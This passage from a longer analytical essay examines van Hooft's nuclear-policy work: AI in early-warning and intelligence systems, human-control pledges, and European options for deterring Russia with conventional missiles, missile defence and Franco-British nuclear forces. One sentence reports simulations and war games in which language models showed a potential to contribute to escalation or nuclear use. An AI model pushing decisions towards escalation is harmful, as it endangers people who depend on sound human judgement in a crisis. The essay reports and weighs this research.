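Horowitz also expects trust in AI to change over time. When a technology is new, people often overrate it and stop looking for errors. Later they may underrate it and ignore good advice. Van Hooft discusses only excessive trust, which may be mainly an early problem. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle this, because states have barely begun to integrate AI into their nuclear systems.

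Van Hooft's case for military caution is strongest for early-warning and launch systems, where the consequences of failure are obvious. It is less reassuring about ordinary intelligence software, which may influence a nuclear decision without having been tested for that purpose. SIPRI focuses on these non-nuclear uses and reaches almost the same conclusion, arguing that AI increases the danger less by removing people than by undermining the conditions they need to exercise judgement. This agreement gives the conclusion some support, though it comes from similar reasoning and not from new evidence of how officials behave.

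Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. A model's bad choices in a simulation show why leaders shouldn't let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but van Hooft already expects leaders to keep that decision. To test his thesis, researchers would have to find out whether officials make worse decisions when a model advises them.

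SIPRI considers the danger greater in Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning, than in China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A mistaken analysis does less harm when a government has hours to find the error.

### Keeping people involved before the decision

Van Hooft thinks it unrealistic to expect armed forces to give up the advantages of AI, so he doesn't call for a ban. He wants nuclear powers to understand where and how AI enters their own systems, and he wants great and middle powers to discuss the risks. SIPRI suggests more specific measures. Operators should learn to challenge AI recommendations and compare several sources, and more than one person should be required to approve critical steps before any nuclear use. The last measure fits the lesson of 1962, but it would be hard to reconcile with the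 sole authority that American, Russian and French presidents have over a launch.

Van Hooft welcomes international efforts such as talks between the United States and China and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a Dutch-Korean initiative. The Dutch parliament has also taken an interest. A round-up by HCSS lists a report in the newspaper *Trouw* on a hearing of 24 April 2024, under a headline about whether AI would help with the nuclear threat. Van Hooft spoke to the foreign affairs committee that day, but HCSS's summary of his remarks is about arms control and great-power rivalry, not AI.

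Some governments had already promised more than control over the final decision. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used similar language in a joint paper that year. The word "informing" covers the stage that worries van Hooft, although his essay doesn't discuss this wording. He is still right that pledges need to go further, because Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions its pledge covers. An analyst who has ten seconds to approve an AI summary is in the loop but has little control over what the president reads.

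China's commitment is narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz was still citing this in spring 2026 as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The agreement is valuable as a rare one between them, but it mainly covers a decision that van Hooft thinks leaders would have kept for themselves anyway.

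Other nuclear powers have promised less. Pakistan joined Britain, France and the United States in endorsing the 2024 REAIM summit's call for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons by October 2025. In separate talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected the idea of "meaningful" human control.

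Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would give governments a place to share information about the machines they deploy and could keep a collision between two drones from becoming a crisis. Intelligence software would be much harder to cover, because rivals cannot see it operate. Van Hooft's advice that governments examine their own systems is more practical for this software, since they can follow it without trusting anyone else.

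## How does he think Europe should deter Russia?

Van Hooft thinks European states should rely less on the United States and build their own advanced conventional weapons, mainly long-range missiles and stealth aircraft. He also wants them to use those weapons to bring Russia back to arms control talks. He made the case to the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch lower house in a short paper, *Kernwapens en Europese Veiligheid* (2024) ("Nuclear weapons and European security").

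### An old doubt about the American promise

In the paper, van Hooft treats Donald Trump's remarks about NATO in early 2024 as the latest sign of the old credibility problem with extended deterrence, the US promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. Doubts about that promise matter because it is the main reason most European states never built a bomb. The promise also makes it hard for Washington to pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, since allies in Europe and Asia count on the possibility that it would.

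Rivalry with China makes the American promise to defend Europe harder to believe. The United States is shifting forces and attention towards Asia, and a president already fighting there might have little to spare for Europe. Europe and the United States also want different things from arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the ground-launched missiles that most directly threatened European cities. Russia violated it, but van Hooft points out that the United States also disliked the limits because of its competition with China. Both countries left the treaty in 2019.

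Without the United States, Europe would have few ways to respond to a limited nuclear attack, such as Russia firing one small nuclear weapon at an air base in Poland. Britain and France could threaten Russian cities, but they have few smaller options. Aircraft from Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey can carry American nuclear bombs under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, but only the American president can release the bombs.

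Van Hooft thinks Europe should invest heavily in cruise missiles, possibly hypersonic missiles, and the newest generations of combat aircraft, preferably made in Europe. He calls this difficult but more feasible, and far less destabilising, than expanding the French and British arsenals, let alone adding new nuclear states. In 2023, he and Ellison argued that a country starting a nuclear programme would invite an attack before it had a working weapon.

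### Why build weapons in order to negotiate?

Boswinkel and van Hooft (2022), in *Not one without the other*, call deterrence and arms control "two sides of the same coin", since both are meant to prevent war. European experts tend to treat them as opposites because one adds weapons and the other removes them. A government rarely gives up a useful weapon because others ask it to, but it may do so to stop a rival from deploying something it fears. Boswinkel and van Hooft therefore suggest that Europeans invest in ground-launched missiles of the ranges the INF Treaty used to ban, to give Russia a reason to discuss its own.

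Van Hooft and Ellison's model is NATO's "Double-Track" decision of December 1979. The Soviet Union was deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Europe and offered talks at the same time. Negotiations began in 1981, but the Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. It returned in January 1985. By then, van Hooft and Ellison argue, Soviet leaders had decided that negotiation was the only way out of a race they would probably lose. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

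The precedent is encouraging, but success took eight years and a good deal of luck. Van Hooft and Ellison acknowledge that a Soviet leader less conciliatory than Mikhail Gorbachev might have escalated instead. The wait was also dangerous. The share of West Germans who feared an imminent war rose from 17% in 1979 to 48% in 1980, and Petrov's false alarm came the same autumn as the Soviet walkout.

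Russia now has the weaker conventional forces and relies on nuclear weapons to compensate, as NATO did in 1979. Boswinkel and van Hooft acknowledge that Russia's losses in Ukraine could push it towards greater dependence on tactical nuclear weapons or towards talks that would spare it an expensive arms race. They want Europe to make such a race harder for Russia by cutting off its supply of the foreign electronics used in its missiles. They do not expect negotiations before a peace process is fully under way, including a Russian withdrawal from Ukrainian territory.

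They also note that the United States could scrap its intermediate-range missiles in 1987 because it had little need of them and kept its advantage in weapons launched from aircraft and ships. This is a problem for their proposal, because Europe would be bargaining with missiles that van Hooft says it needs in case the Americans leave. Europe would lose part of its deterrent by trading them away, but Russia has less reason to negotiate if Europe can't give them up. A treaty that limited only ground-launched missiles would ease the problem, since Europe could keep the rest.

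### What separates good fear from bad fear?

In *Good Fear, Bad Fear*, van Hooft and Ellison try to work out which weapons would bring Russia to the table. "Good fear" is the belief that Russia's position will slowly get worse unless it negotiates. "Bad fear" is the belief that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, which would encourage it to escalate or to put its forces on a more dangerous footing. They use three tests to tell which kind a weapon is likely to cause:

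- The threat should grow by degrees, so that Russia never faces a sudden choice between a secure arsenal and none.
- Russia should have enough time to see the decline coming and respond with diplomacy.
- The weapon should suit Russia's particular circumstances and should not threaten the survival of the state or its government in other ways.

Three capabilities pass, though missile defence does so less comfortably than the others.

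| Capability | How it would press Russia | What talks could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft that can fly low | From Finland they could reach the nuclear bases on the Kola Peninsula | Limits on conventional forces, possibly also on missiles and warheads | Russia is unlikely to give up missiles in return for fewer aircraft |
| Precise conventional missiles | They could destroy launchers and other parts of the nuclear force | A new treaty like the INF Treaty | Some military experts doubt that they could really threaten Russia's second strike |
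| Missile defence | Fewer Russian missiles would get through | Missile stockpiles and warhead ceilings | Europe would not want to give it up, so it has little to trade |

Van Hooft and Ellison expect missile defence to work only alongside the other two. NATO's Aegis Ashore system, with sites in Romania and Poland, has stopped about 83% of its targets in tests. If each interception were independent, the chance of stopping ten missiles out of ten would be only about 16%. That is poor protection for a city, but it is why Van Hooft and Ellison can call missile defence a gradual pressure, one that makes retaliation less certain without coming close to preventing it.

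They reject cyberattacks on missiles before launch and weapons against satellites, even though Russian experts ranked space weapons as their greatest concern in a 2022 survey that the authors cite. Cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so Europe could not display them as a warning or let Russia watch them develop. Attacks on satellites or command networks could also look like the start of a nuclear first strike. In one of the paper's few references to AI, the authors put AI-assisted cyberattacks on missiles and command systems in the same category.

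### Does the plan contradict his own theory?

Weapons that threaten Russia's nuclear forces are a form of damage limitation, which van Hooft says is destabilising. He and Ellison call the pursuit of damage limitation "hugely risky", but they are willing to weaken first-strike stability for some years in the hope of a safer agreement later. They think the risk is acceptable because Europe would add the weapons slowly and openly, and would explain publicly what it wanted in return.

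That answer gives a good reason to prefer missiles to cyberattacks. It is less convincing as a way to control Russian fear, because Europe can't know how close Moscow thinks it is to losing its deterrent. If Russian planners expected 100 warheads to survive an American attack and believed they needed 80, a European force that could destroy another ten would worry them, and one that could destroy 25 would take them below their minimum. Europe might see both as modest steps. Russia also has to count European weapons on top of the much larger American force, so a small addition could seem to complete a first-strike capability.

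If Russia doubts its second strike, Europe gains leverage, but a crisis also becomes more dangerous. Van Hooft and Ellison write that precise conventional missiles can undermine crisis stability when a state has such doubts, but they think this is less likely to be a concern with Russia. If Russia has no such doubts, it has little reason to bargain. Van Hooft and Ellison could reply that Russia may trust its arsenal today but worry about the one it will have in ten years. That argument works while the missiles are still on order. Once they are in service and talks have failed, they permanently threaten Russian nuclear forces and Europe has no treaty. Russia could then adopt launch-on-warning, and van Hooft and Ellison say little about what Europe should do in that case.

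So their answer is only partly sufficient. The weapons might still be worth having, because they would help Europe deter and fight a conventional war even if Russia never negotiated. European governments could reduce the danger by planning to use them against airfields, depots and bridges rather than nuclear launchers. But Russia couldn't verify such a plan, and if it did believe the plan, it would have less reason to make concessions.

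Ellison has since changed position. Ellison and Tielemans (2026), in *Europeanising NATO*, describe damage limitation as an American concept that is "illogical for smaller European governments focused on territorial defence". The 2023 paper had recommended weapons because they suggested a growing European capability for damage limitation. The two positions aren't strictly incompatible, since a government can use a capability as a bargaining chip without basing its war plans on it. Still, Ellison and Tielemans put more weight on crisis communication, reassurance and de-escalation. Other scholars are still exploring the earlier idea. In *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?*, Desmaele and Cooper (2026) examine conventional counterforce as a way for Europe to deter Russia and manage escalation.

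### The case for a stronger European nuclear deterrent

Conventional missiles can destroy an air base or a headquarters, but they can't threaten destruction on the scale of a nuclear attack. If the United States left, Europe would still need something to deter Russia from using nuclear weapons. *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares five options, including a larger French and British role and reliance on conventional deterrence alone.

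In 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", which gives the French arsenal a larger role in protecting Europe. Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, calls it a revolution in French policy that would complement the American guarantee without replacing it. German troops were due to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time that year, according to RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*.

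Russian missile defence gives Britain and France another reason to do more. Sidharth Kaushal, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, warns that a limited British or French strike might fail if Russia could intercept roughly 90% of the missiles, as Israel and the United States reportedly did against Iran in 2024 (Kyiv Post's *Moscow’s Expanding Air Defenses May Undermine Europe’s Nuclear Arsenal* summarises the work). At that rate, only four warheads out of 40 would get through. Russia would find it hard to match, because submarine-launched missiles are faster than the Iranian ones and can carry decoys. Four warheads might still deter an attack on Britain or France, but might be less convincing as protection for Estonia.

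Van Hooft's claim that conventional weapons are far less destabilising than larger French and British arsenals is also open to question. Under his own theory, extra warheads on hidden submarines mainly protect their owner's ability to retaliate, whereas precise missiles and stealth aircraft threaten the other side's. A few more French submarine warheads might therefore alarm Russia less than a large European missile force within reach of its nuclear bases. His claim is stronger for small nuclear weapons meant for battlefield use. He and Ellison argue that the battlefield in Europe is so close to cities that a "limited" nuclear war could quickly spread to attacks on them.

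The nuclear option also has practical problems. EPC (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that Britain and France built their forces mainly for national defence. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, thinks the French policy will help only if Paris coordinates closely with its allies, because mixed signals and disputes over bases could weaken NATO. Everts (2026) says that a truly European version of the French deterrent is still a long way off. He also notes that Washington insists its nuclear protection remains in place and wants to station nuclear weapons in more European countries, even as it tries to reduce its troops there. For now, European governments are discussing how to add to the American guarantee more than how to replace it.

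### What has he done at RAND Europe?

*Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents*, a study for the British Ministry of Defence, is the RAND Europe work closest to this debate. The researchers read what Russian military experts published between 2010 and 2024. Van Hooft, Zsofia Wolford and James Black discuss the study as their own work in their September 2025 article.

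The Russian experts wrote mostly about the American arsenal and rarely about the British and French ones. They believed Britain could inflict unacceptable damage on Russia, but considered its deterrent weaker than the French one because its missiles come from the United States. They saw France as highly independent and its weapons as credible, but did not think those weapons were directed at Russia. RAND found that the experts paid close attention to conventional long-range strike, which supports van Hooft's choice of weapons. But published articles are imperfect evidence, because military writers may be trying to influence foreign readers and secret war plans may differ from what they publish.

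Wolford and colleagues think Russian opinion began to change in 2025. That July, Britain and France declared that they would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe, and they set up a joint group to steer nuclear cooperation. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said Moscow would take the "aggregate potential" of the two arsenals into account. Britain had also announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Wolford and colleagues expect the aircraft to have little effect on Russian views, because Washington would keep control of the bombs.

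They think Europe also needs conventional missiles to deter Russia. France, Germany, Italy and Poland began a joint project in 2024 to develop cruise missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, and Britain plans to produce 7,000 long-range weapons. Progress will be slow, because few European countries apart from France, Norway and Turkey know how to develop such missiles.

RAND Europe's project on inadvertent escalation deals with the dangers of these same weapons, including how entanglement could turn a conventional war between NATO and Russia into a nuclear one. The project follows on from the subject of *Pathways to Disaster*. It draws on the Cold War in Europe and more recent thinking about the Western Pacific, and uses scenarios and war games to train British and NATO officials. Van Hooft opened the project's seminar series in 2025, which the British Defence Nuclear Organisation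 supports, but he may not have led the research.

His exact part in some other RAND texts is also unclear. He may well have written *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a RAND commentary that first appeared in *The Conversation*, but the evidence is not conclusive. RAND says he heads the Deterrence Initiative and has written for *The Conversation*, and the commentary makes a point he has made elsewhere, that European doubts about deterrence are older than the current American administration.

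The same caution applies to RAND's *What Is Europe's Strategy for Success Against Russia?* (2025), which goes further than *Good Fear, Bad Fear*. It recommends exploiting Russia's fears of attacks on its nuclear installations and of popular uprisings like those in Georgia and Ukraine. Exploiting the fear of uprisings conflicts with the 2023 advice not to threaten the survival of the Russian government. If van Hooft wrote the commentary, he had moved to a riskier position, but it would be unfair to assume he did.

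### Has he changed his mind?

The emphasis in van Hooft's published work has changed. In an early 2024 paper, he presented conventional weapons as a better choice than larger French and British nuclear arsenals. By September 2025, he, Wolford and a third co-author were calling stronger European nuclear and conventional capabilities "an unavoidable necessity" and describing Franco-British nuclear cooperation as central. They did not ask for more warheads, so their article doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper. Because it was co-written, its wording may not reflect van Hooft's views alone.

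The article still recommends long-range conventional weapons and treats them as leverage for arms control, including limits on Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. It concedes that such limits are not politically feasible in the short term, much as Boswinkel and van Hooft had in 2022. The main change was in Europe's circumstances, as American support had become less certain and Britain and France had made new promises since van Hooft wrote for the Dutch parliament.

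In this work, van Hooft writes about missiles, aircraft, missile defence and the networks that connect them, but says little about AI. He mentions it only twice in his parliamentary paper, as a feature of the third nuclear age and as a subject that could open talks with China, South Korea and Japan. The 2025 article doesn't discuss it. AI is still indirectly relevant, because van Hooft and Ellison want European weapons to work without American surveillance and intelligence. Europe would then have to find and track distant targets itself, and armed forces increasingly use AI for that task.
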